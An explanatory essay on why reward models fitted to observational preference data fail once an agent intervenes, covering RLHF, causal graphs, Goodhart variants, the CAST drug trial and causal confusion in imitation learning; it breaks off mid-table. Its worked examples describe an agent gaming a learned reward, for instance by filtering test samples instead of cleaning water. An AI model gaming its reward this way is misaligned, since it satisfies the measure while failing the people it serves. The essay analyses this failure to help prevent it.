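# Why rewards learned from observation fail when an agent starts intervening

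## Observation, intervention and learned rewards

A falling barometer is a sign of rain, so it can help someone decide whether to take a coat. But pushing the needle up would not prevent rain, because the needle does not affect the weather. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the correlation between needle and storm would disappear if an experimenter set the dial with a randomizing device, without regard to the pressure.

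Many AI systems learn their goals from records of human judgement or behaviour. Their developers fit a function that predicts which outcomes people approve of, then train the system to score as high as it can on that function. The function may rely on signs that were correlated with good outcomes in the records but didn't cause them, as a barometer's needle moves with the weather. A system that can change those signs directly may raise its score without helping anyone.

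The *goal* is the quantity that people want to increase. The learner usually cannot measure it directly, so it relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A *reward model* is a function that scores outcomes. Developers fit it to human judgements or behaviour, and an agent then maximizes the score. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates a policy with a thermostat that observes the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. By trial and error, it might learn the policy "on below 70, otherwise off". The designer can write down the thermostat's reward, but nobody can do that for a helpful answer or a considerate robot, so developers use reward models for those.

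### Fitting a reward, then maximizing it

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains an existing agent in two steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of a robot moving, and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Second, the agent produces new outcomes, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring outcomes more frequent.

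Lambert traces the modern form of RLHF to work in 2017 on agents that play Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard for language models in 2022, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but RLHF is still the main method for training style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert calls RLHF's reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

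To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set it out as follows. Each outcome has a reward *r* that nobody observes, and the probability that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

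Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 75 prefer A. The formula matches this result when r(A) − r(B) = ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If a third answer, C, beats B in 90 of 100 comparisons, then r(C) − r(B) = ln(90/10), or about 2.20. Setting B's score to 0 gives A a score of 1.10 and C a score of 2.20. Nobody has compared C with A, but the model predicts that 75% of people would prefer C, because C scores 1.10 higher than A, the same gap as between A and B. Adding 5 to all three scores would change none of these predictions, so the data determine only the differences between scores.

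In practice the reward model is a neural network that takes in an outcome and returns a number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}}$$

which falls as winners score further above losers. The network can therefore score outcomes that no person has judged, and the second step depends on its doing so. It does this through features of the outcomes. Nothing in the formula separates a feature that made people prefer the winner from a feature that winners merely tended to have.

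### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Causal graphs make that distinction exact. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. In the graphs used here, no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The barometer's graph has arrows from air pressure to the needle and to the storm. Air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

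Each node also has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes, and usually some random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the old equation for the flame no longer applies, because the flame burns at its new height whatever the gas level is. The meat cooks differently but the gas knob stays where it was, because the change travels only forward along the arrows.

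Setting a variable from outside in this way is an *intervention*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines do(X = x) as replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function alone. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. So P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when something forces X to equal x.

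Not every deliberate action is an intervention in this strict sense. If an experimenter sets the dial to match the air pressure, the dial still predicts storms, although it does not cause them. It therefore matters what a policy responds to. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats a policy as a more general intervention, in which a new rule replaces the process that previously chose the action. The rule can respond only to variables the agent can see, even if the previous decision-maker saw others.

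### A case in numbers

The same encyclopedia entry on causal models has a small example in which the two probabilities come apart. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work (90% of deficient days, against 10% of others), and it makes her likely to get a migraine (again 90% against 10%). Bananas have no effect on migraines. Over 1,000 typical days, the expected counts are these:

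| | Deficient days | Other days | All days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Days with a banana | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Migraines on those days | 162 | 8 | 170 |
| Days without a banana | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Migraines on those days | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Migraines if she eats a banana every day | 180 | 80 | 260 |

The first four rows are observations. Cheryl gets a migraine on 170 of her 260 banana days, so P(migraine | banana) is about 0.65. Without a banana, she gets one on 90 of 740 days, or about 0.12. Bananas are therefore a strong predictor of migraines in her diary. The last row is an intervention. If she eats a banana every day no matter what, she has 260 migraines in 1,000 days, so P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26. The probability is also 0.26 if she gives up bananas altogether.

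The two calculations use the same migraine rates and differ only in how they weight them:

$$P(M \mid B) = \sum_k P(M \mid k)\,P(k \mid B) \qquad P(M \mid do(B)) = \sum_k P(M \mid k)\,P(k)$$

Here *k* indicates whether the day is deficient. Seeing a banana raises the probability of a deficiency from 0.20 to 0.69, but forcing a banana on Cheryl leaves it at 0.20.

Confounding can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Younger patients recover more easily, and treatment 0 is the better treatment. For one value of the example's free parameter, the recorded recovery rate is 25% under treatment 1 and zero under treatment 0. If everyone received the same treatment, 20% would recover under treatment 1 and 40% under treatment 0, so an agent that relied on the records would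 choose the worse treatment for everyone.

Observation and intervention agree when the only link between X and Y is the effect of X on Y. Random assignment ensures this because a coin flip shares no causes with the outcome. Without randomization, an analyst can sometimes get the same result by holding other variables fixed. Under Pearl's *back-door criterion*, observation and intervention agree within groups that share the same values of a set of variables Z if Z contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Z blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path where two arrowheads do not meet. Z also blocks a path if two arrowheads meet at a variable on it and Z includes neither that variable nor any of its effects.

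Cheryl's deficiency satisfies the criterion, and the table supports this. Her migraine rate is 90% on deficient days and 10% on other days, whether or not she eats a banana. If Y causes X, however, no choice of Z satisfies the criterion, because the path to block is a single arrow from Y to X, with no variable on it to hold fixed. If X also has no effect on Y, setting X does not change the probability of Y.

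Kobalczyk and van der Schaar translate such conditions into three requirements on preference data. First, the recorded choice must be the one that person would make when shown that prompt and those answers. Second, no hidden factor may influence both which texts people see and which they prefer. Medical expertise could be such a factor when users write their own prompts, because experts ask questions that draw technical answers and also prefer technical answers. Third, every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. No dataset comes close to covering all possible texts, so a reward model has to generalize through features such as length, tone and accuracy. The third requirement therefore applies to combinations of features. If every accurate answer in the data is also long, a model trained on it cannot learn how much people value accuracy apart from length.

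### Where a proxy stands in relation to the goal

A *downstream proxy* is a proxy that is an effect of the goal. For example, cleaner water produces a better result on a laboratory test for common contaminants. Someone who filters the sample but not the supply improves the result without improving the water.

A proxy can also be a cause of the goal, as hours of practice are a cause of piano skill. Acting on the proxy then helps, up to a point. But a student who practises eighteen hours a day harms other causes of good playing, such as sleep.

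The two can also be effects of a common cause, like the barometer needle and the storm, or they may have no causal connection at all. The number of pirates fell over the last two centuries while average temperatures rose. People know that more piracy would not cool the planet, but a learning algorithm lacks that common sense. With thousands of candidate features and only a few hundred comparisons, some features will match the labels by chance.

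Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to fail once people make it a target. This applies whether the measure correlates with the goal by chance, as a cause, as an effect or through a common cause, but the remedies differ. More data will expose a chance correlation but generally will not distinguish between the other three. If the variables take discrete values and nothing is known about the form of the equations, a correlation between two of them fits equally well with either one causing the other or with a hidden common cause. Stronger assumptions, such as nonlinear equations with additive noise, can sometimes settle the direction, but they need to be justified.

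### What the reward model learns and what the agent needs

Let F stand for the features of an outcome, A for human approval and G for the goal. The first step of reward learning estimates how A varies with F in the recorded data. The second step chooses a policy π, which replaces whatever process produced the outcomes in that data. People care about the expected value of G under do(π). The reward model captures which features go with approval in its data, but choosing a good policy requires predicting what the agent's actions will bring about. The same problem arises in behavioural cloning, where a system copies an expert's recorded actions instead of learning a reward.

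In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) uses Pearl's notation to state that a reward model fitted to observational preferences does not learn P(Y | do(response)), where Y is the true preference. Fokoué's examples of misleading features are length, bullet points and a confident tone. The general claim needs some qualification, because in most preference data for language models, a model wrote the answers and a person then reacted to them, so the answer as a whole did cause the verdict. The confounding is among features that occur together within answers. If the longer answers in the data were also more thorough, the comparisons support a reward for length about as well as a reward for thoroughness, and a policy can add length without being more thorough. Approval is also only a proxy for the goal, so a reward model could predict perfectly what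 people will approve of and still miss what is good for them.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) draw the first of these gaps as a causal graph in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Some features of a situation determine the true reward. Others, called nuisance variables, do not affect it but may correlate with the features that do, perhaps because both share a cause or because of how someone collected the data. A reward model can rely on the nuisance variables and still predict held-out preferences almost perfectly, because the correlation still holds in held-out pairs from the same source. The correlation can break in the second step, when the agent starts to produce its own situations.

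## Why a proxy caused by the goal stops tracking it

The water test can be put into numbers. Let V be the cleanliness of a water company's supply, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, let P be the test result, and let T be the amount of filtering that a sample gets on its way to the laboratory. The laboratory adds a random error N, independent of V, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so that

$$P = V + T + N$$

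V is the goal and P is a proxy caused by V. While the company collected its records, nobody filtered a sample, so T was 0 in every case. A costly one-off survey measured V for the same records, and an analyst used the results to fit a reward that predicts V from P.

The fit looks good in the records, where P has a variance of 1.25 and therefore a correlation with V of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. The best slope is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P, which is 1/1.25, so the fitted reward is 0.8P. If V and N follow normal distributions, 0.8P is exactly the mean of V at each value of P, and no more flexible function of P would predict V better.

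### Choosing a case and setting a value

Suppose the company selects the records where the test result P was 3. V averages 2.4 in those cases, and laboratory error accounts for the other 0.6. Now suppose someone writes a 3 on the report regardless of what the laboratory found. This is the intervention do(P = 3), and V then averages 0, as it does across all the records.

*Selection*, or picking out cases, changes only which cases the company looks at. The water, the samples and the laboratory stay as they were, so the relationship in the records still holds. Selection is also limited to the cases in the records, fewer than four in a thousand of which have a P of 3 or more, whereas an intervention can produce any number of 3s.

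A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is fit to maximize. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026), a conference talk, proposes testing instead whether improvements in the proxy keep bringing matching improvements in the target as optimization proceeds.

### Ten units of effort

An agent usually raises a proxy by acting on one of its causes. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort, and can spend each unit either cleaning the reservoir, which raises V by 1, or filtering the sample, which raises T by 3 because the sample is small and easier to clean.

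If the agent puts all its effort into T, P rises by 30 and the fitted reward predicts a gain of 24 in V, but the actual gain is 0. If the agent puts all its effort into V, P rises by 10 and the predicted gain is 8, but the actual gain is 10. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward will therefore filter samples and do nothing to the reservoir.

The reward gives the wrong value for both options. Its slope of 0.8 discounts every point of P by a fifth, which is right for choosing among the records, because a high P there was partly laboratory error. But when the agent cleans the water, the resulting rise in P contains no extra laboratory error, so the discount is a mistake.

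*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) studies how people adapt to a scoring rule. It calls a response *improvement* if it raises the target itself, and *gaming* if it changes the prediction without changing the target. Both are interventions on a person's features, and telling them apart requires knowing what the target would have been without the change.

Trial and error won't necessarily correct the agent. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives a simple example in which an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by another rule, mistook a correlate of its objective for a cause. An on-policy algorithm, which learns from its own actions, did not. But learning from its own actions helps an agent only if it observes the goal. The water company's agent observes the fitted reward instead, which rises by the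 predicted 2.4 with each unit of filtering.

### What changes the verdict

If the agent cannot reach the samples, it can affect P only through V, and the proxy is safe. The reward still understates the gain from cleaning, but more reward means cleaner water. The reward becomes unsafe once the agent can reach the sample bottles, even though neither the reward nor the data behind it has changed.

The agent's choice also depends on which of the two methods takes less effort. If a unit of effort raised T by less than 1, the agent would clean the water, because that would take less effort to produce a good test result.

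Better data may or may not help. The table shows what the analyst would fit to four sets of records. T has a variance of 1 in the sets where it varies.

| Records | Fitted reward | Predicted gain from effort on T | Predicted gain from effort on V |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| T is always 0 | 0.8P | 24 | 8 |
| T varies, but nobody records it | 0.44P | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| T varies independently of V, and the analyst sees it | 0.8(P − T) | 0 | 8 |
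| T varies and has a correlation of 0.5 with V, and the analyst sees it | 0.75P − 0.625T | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| *Actual gain* | | *0* | *10* |

When T varies unobserved, it acts as extra noise. The slope falls and the correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.67, so the analyst might notice that the test is unreliable. But the lower slope shrinks both predictions by the same factor. Effort on T still looks three times as good as effort on V, so the agent makes the same choice.

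When the analyst can see T and it varies independently of V, the records include clean results from filtered samples of dirty water. The fitted reward then subtracts the effect of filtering, and the error disappears. Seeing T would not be enough if T had stayed at 0, because 0.8P, 0.8(P − T) and 0.8P + 5T would all fit the records equally well, and the result would depend on the fitting method. Those records would lack *overlap*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's requirement that every combination of features can appear.

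In the fourth row, filtering is more common where the water is already clean, perhaps because well-funded districts tend to have both. T then predicts V without affecting it, so the reward gives filtering some credit. The agent still makes the right choice, but it would switch to filtering if each unit of effort raised T by more than 6.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways a proxy can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divided them further.

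*Regressional* failure is the gap between 3 and 2.4 in the water company's records. Anyone who selects for high proxy values also selects for noise. This happens with every imperfect proxy, but the effect is mild because records with a P of 3 still have cleaner water on average than records with a P of 2.

*Extremal* failure occurs when very high values of the proxy lie outside the range where its old relationship to the goal holds. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between a model that was always an approximation, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve, and a real change in the relationship, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge can measure properly.

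*Causal* failure occurs when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. *Adversarial* failure involves a second agent with its own aims. For example, in a story from colonial India that may not be true, British officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures can affect someone who only selects among existing cases, but causal failure needs an intervention. In the water example, if the laboratory made no errors, P and V would have a correlation of 1 in the records and the regressional gap would vanish. The fitted reward would then be P itself, but effort on T with a predicted gain of 30 would still produce no gain in V. Causal failure does not need an extreme value either. A third of a unit of effort on T moves P from 0 to 1, an ordinary test result, without changing V.

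The causal and extremal kinds often occur together, though. Ten units of effort on T raise P to 30, about 27 standard deviations above its mean. Even when P has an ordinary value, the sample has been filtered, and the records contain no filtered samples. Whether that counts as leaving the range of the data depends on whether unrecorded variables count.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal cases, which differ in what someone intervenes on. In the first, someone sets a shared cause of the goal and the metric. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, those skills no longer account for much of the difference between pupils, and scores on one test become a poorer guide to scores on another, though the pupils may still be better off. In the second, someone sets an intermediary between the goal and the metric, as the water company would by sending the laboratory bottled water. In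 the third, someone manipulates the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

A wrong belief about causes does not by itself produce a causal failure. A sailor who thinks barometers cause storms, and stays in port when the needle falls, will do as well as one who understands air pressure. When such beliefs lead to errors under selection, Manheim and Garrabrant classify those errors as regressional or extremal.

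Effort on T belongs to two of the four kinds. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the *normal cobra effect*, an incentive leads an agent to change a cause of the metric, such as T, that was constant or unobserved when the designer studied the system. They list the effect as adversarial because a second agent is responsible, but they also describe it as a form of causal failure, which is how the agent's action breaks the link. Who acts can still matter for the remedy. A company can sometimes keep a metric secret from its employees, but it cannot train an agent on a reward without letting that reward shape the agent's behaviour.

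Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes treating all Goodhart failures as mistakes about causes: which variables and arrows exist, how a variable responds to its causes, or how the noise is distributed. Leaving T out is then a mistake about structure, and fitting a line to a curve is a mistake about function. This is a reasonable account of what an agent would need to know. It fits regressional failure less well, because the drop from 3 to 2.4 can occur without any mistake, and the fitted reward predicts it exactly.

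Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that caution helps less against causal failures than against regressional and extremal ones. Designers can limit regressional and extremal failures by optimizing less hard and checking results as they go. But an agent that tries to minimize its side effects will predict them with the same faulty causal model that misled it in the first place. The water example partly supports this. An agent with 1 unit of effort instead of 10 will still spend it on T, so a smaller budget wastes less effort but doesn't make the water any cleaner.

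### An intervention on a proxy in medicine

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested such an intervention on patients in the late 1980s. After a heart attack, some people have frequent premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and they are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, but nobody knew whether this would save lives.

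The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable monitor recorded the beats. By March 1989, one of the drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of 2,309 recruits. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to active treatment or a placebo, so the trial compared patients whose proxy was known to respond to treatment.

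According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators went on testing moricizine in a second trial, but ended that early too because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

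Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, but it makes the outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives drugs for ventricular arrhythmia as a notable example.

CAST has a different causal structure from the water example, because clean water causes a good test result but survival cannot cause the heartbeats that came before it. Damage to the heart may cause both premature beats and sudden death, and the beats may also trigger some of the deaths. Filtering a sample also does nothing to the reservoir, so at worst it wastes effort. If premature beats had been only a sign of damage, and the drugs had only suppressed them, the two groups in CAST would have died at about the same rate. Because patients were assigned at random, the higher death rate among those given the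 drugs shows that the drugs did harm.

It does not show how, but *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives three possible sources of the paradox, following VanderWeele. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy, a confounder may explain the correlation between the proxy and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the proxy in some people while the proxy affects the outcome only in others. The first seems the most likely explanation for CAST. The investigators' final paper called the mechanism unknown, while *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* (2025) links the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) warns against applying the result to other kinds of heart disease, because the trial enrolled a narrow, high-risk group.

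*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better values of the proxy must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the proxy, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people *with the same proxy value*. Both kinds of effort in the water example meet the first two conditions, but only cleaning meets the third. Without any effort, water with test result P has an average cleanliness of 0.8P. After one unit of effort on cleaning (V), the average at the same test result is 0.8P + 0.2, and after one unit on filtering (T) it is 0.8P − 2.4. Checking the third condition requires measurements of V from cases where the agent has acted, and the original records have none.

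### When more optimization helps and when it harms

An imperfect proxy does not have to fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can leave out most of what people care about and still rank the available options correctly. Several recent papers try to identify when this happens, using different definitions of optimization.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy P as the goal V plus a discrepancy N, and examines what happens to the goal among the cases with the highest proxy values. Pushing the proxy higher stops helping the goal under a *weak* Goodhart effect and harms it under a *strong* one. When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If the goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between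 proxy and goal among the top cases fades very slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation can turn negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be when the discrepancy between proxy and goal is heavy-tailed. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of cases can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

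Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the discrepancy to depend on the goal. They add a *benign* effect, in which the correlation among the top cases goes to zero while the goal keeps rising. This is what happens when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, then for a high threshold *m*,

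$$E[\text{goal} \mid \text{proxy} > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

The water company's records have a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, which gives 0.8m, consistent with the fitted reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which large discrepancies tend to come with small values of the goal. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a *lighter* tail, so tail weight alone is not a reliable warning sign.

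In both papers, optimizing means selecting cases with a high proxy. The water test is benign by that standard, and a company can trust it to choose among existing reservoirs. But the same test is useless as a reward for an agent that can filter samples. No result about the distribution of V and P in the records can distinguish these two uses, because the records are the same for both. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) explicitly include causal structure in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They separate ordinary confounding from two other arrangements of goal, proxy and covariates, and conclude that a learner that ignores the structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

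*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the true utility depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources restrict which states are feasible. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on an omitted feature could instead raise one that the proxy includes. In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, the true utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which gives a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), where the utility is 6, and a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), where it is 4.

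Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which proxy optimization becomes arbitrarily harmful. Neth objects that the condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Neth's alternative, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If both hold, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they started, though the argument allows for gains before then.

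Neth also distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state from the loss relative to the status quo. When the water company filters samples, the first loss is 10 and the second is 0. The second loss is above 0 if some of the agent's effort was already doing good. Suppose 4 of the 10 units had been keeping the reservoir at its current standard, and V falls by 1 for each of those units withdrawn. An agent that moves all 10 units to filtering samples would lower V to −4.

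Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent with a fixed budget of effort falls short of the best feasible state when its evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality. The agent spends too little effort on the other dimensions, much as employees in Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model shift their effort towards tasks their employer can measure. The result does not imply that having the agent is worse than having no agent.

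Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each tool adds a dimension of quality and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Evaluation will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions unless the resources for it grow as fast. This matches the water example, where access to the sample bottles made a safe proxy unsafe. But the argument assumes that evaluating each added dimension takes some minimum amount of extra resources, and a single judge with broad knowledge might cover many dimensions at once.

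A proxy can reward everything people value and still go wrong because it strikes different trade-offs than people would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the feasible states are bounded, a catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier, where gaining on one feature means losing on another, is catastrophic by people's own standards. The theorem does not establish how likely anyone is to end up with such a proxy.

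Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward on outcomes must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as maximizing an arbitrary reward leads to worse results relative to the safety threshold. The second is 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain. The agent needs to know about many safe outcomes because most of them will be unattainable.

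How demanding this is depends on the values assumed. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the term that represents an arbitrary reward, and *p* at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures, since describing one outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption only by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes and not at all between groups, whereas reward models rely on generalizing from one outcome to another.

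The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information a proxy may carry, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than acting without information. They limit optimization by penalizing the agent for departing from a set of baseline policies. In the water example, this would work differently from cutting the agent's effort. If the baseline policies clean reservoirs to varying degrees and never filter samples, the penalty rules out filtering, and a higher P again means cleaner water. If some of them filter samples, the agent can raise its reward by following those policies more often.

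## Causal confusion in imitation learning

An agent can mistake a sign for a cause even when it isn't maximizing a reward. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy on recorded pairs of situation and expert action to predict what the expert would do. This is supervised learning and needs no trial and error. Developers can check the policy's predictions against recordings they held back from training. But once the policy takes over, its actions affect which situations it meets, and these may differ from those the expert met.

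*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A network learns to predict the driver's braking from images that show both the road and the dashboard. The light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts what the driver does next, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts braking well on the recordings but drives badly. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to rely on the road and drives well.

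De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, and later papers mostly call it *causal confusion*. A learner with this problem typically performs worse when it has more information.

### The brake light in numbers

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames. A pedestrian is ahead in 500 of them, and the driver brakes in exactly those frames. The driver presses and releases the brake ten times. The light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame.

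| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian ahead, driver brakes | 490 | 10 |
| Road clear, driver does not brake | 10 | 490 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver in 98% of the 1,000 frames. The rule "brake when a pedestrian is ahead" matches in all of them, so a learner that recognized pedestrians perfectly would choose it. But pedestrians are harder to recognize than a light. If the network's pedestrian detector is right in a random 95% of frames, the light rule fits better.

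Combining the light and the detector does not help. When the light is off and the detector reports a pedestrian, the report is correct in about 10 frames and false in about 25, so the best prediction is still not to brake. The detector would have to be right more than 98% of the time to change any prediction.

On the road, a car that follows the light rule and starts with its brake off will never brake for anyone. Its light is off, so it does not brake, and the light stays off. The detector rule fits the recording less well, but it would brake in 95% of the frames with a pedestrian.

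An experimenter could expose the error by switching the light on at random. P(brake | light on) is 0.98, but P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.5, because the driver ignores the light and a pedestrian is ahead half the time.

### What a robust policy has to model

De Haan and colleagues represent such cases with a causal graph. The previous state and action affect the variables in the current state, but only some of those variables affect the expert's next action. The others, such as the light, are nuisance variables, which correlate with that action only because both depend on the previous state and action.

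When the policy replaces the expert, the distribution of states changes. De Haan and colleagues represent any such change as an intervention on the state. A policy that models P(action | do(state)) correctly is therefore robust to the change, while one that fits P(action | state) in the recordings may not be.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also proves that modelling P(action | do(state)) correctly requires the right causal graph. If someone sets every state variable from outside, the expert's action depends only on the variables with an arrow into it. So if a learner's model agrees with the expert's on P(action | do(state)) everywhere, and each model's variables are independent only where its graph implies it, the two graphs must have the same arrows.

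With *n* state variables there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, and recordings alone may not be enough to identify the right one. Standard methods of causal discovery test whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a control task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They added the expert's previous action to the state as a nuisance variable. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard algorithm would conclude that none of the three was a cause. The test fails because the past almost completely determines the current state, so observing the current state adds almost no information about the action. De Haan and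 colleagues therefore choose between graphs by intervening, either with trial runs or by asking the expert.

### Tests in games and simulated driving

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" measured how much a misleading input harms imitation in five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the *confounded* version of each task, the learner could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. In the *original* version, the extra number was random noise and the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

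Every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained on the original versions approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained on the confounded versions needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The confounded policy for Pong predicted held-out actions better than the original policy but scored lower when it played.

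De Haan and colleagues cite results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) as a case of causal confusion that nobody had deliberately introduced. Wang and colleagues trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames with the game's own navigation system as the expert. One policy also received the car's recent path. They tested the policies at eight new locations. If a car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, and they counted each takeover as an intervention (in the everyday sense).

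| | Without history | With history |
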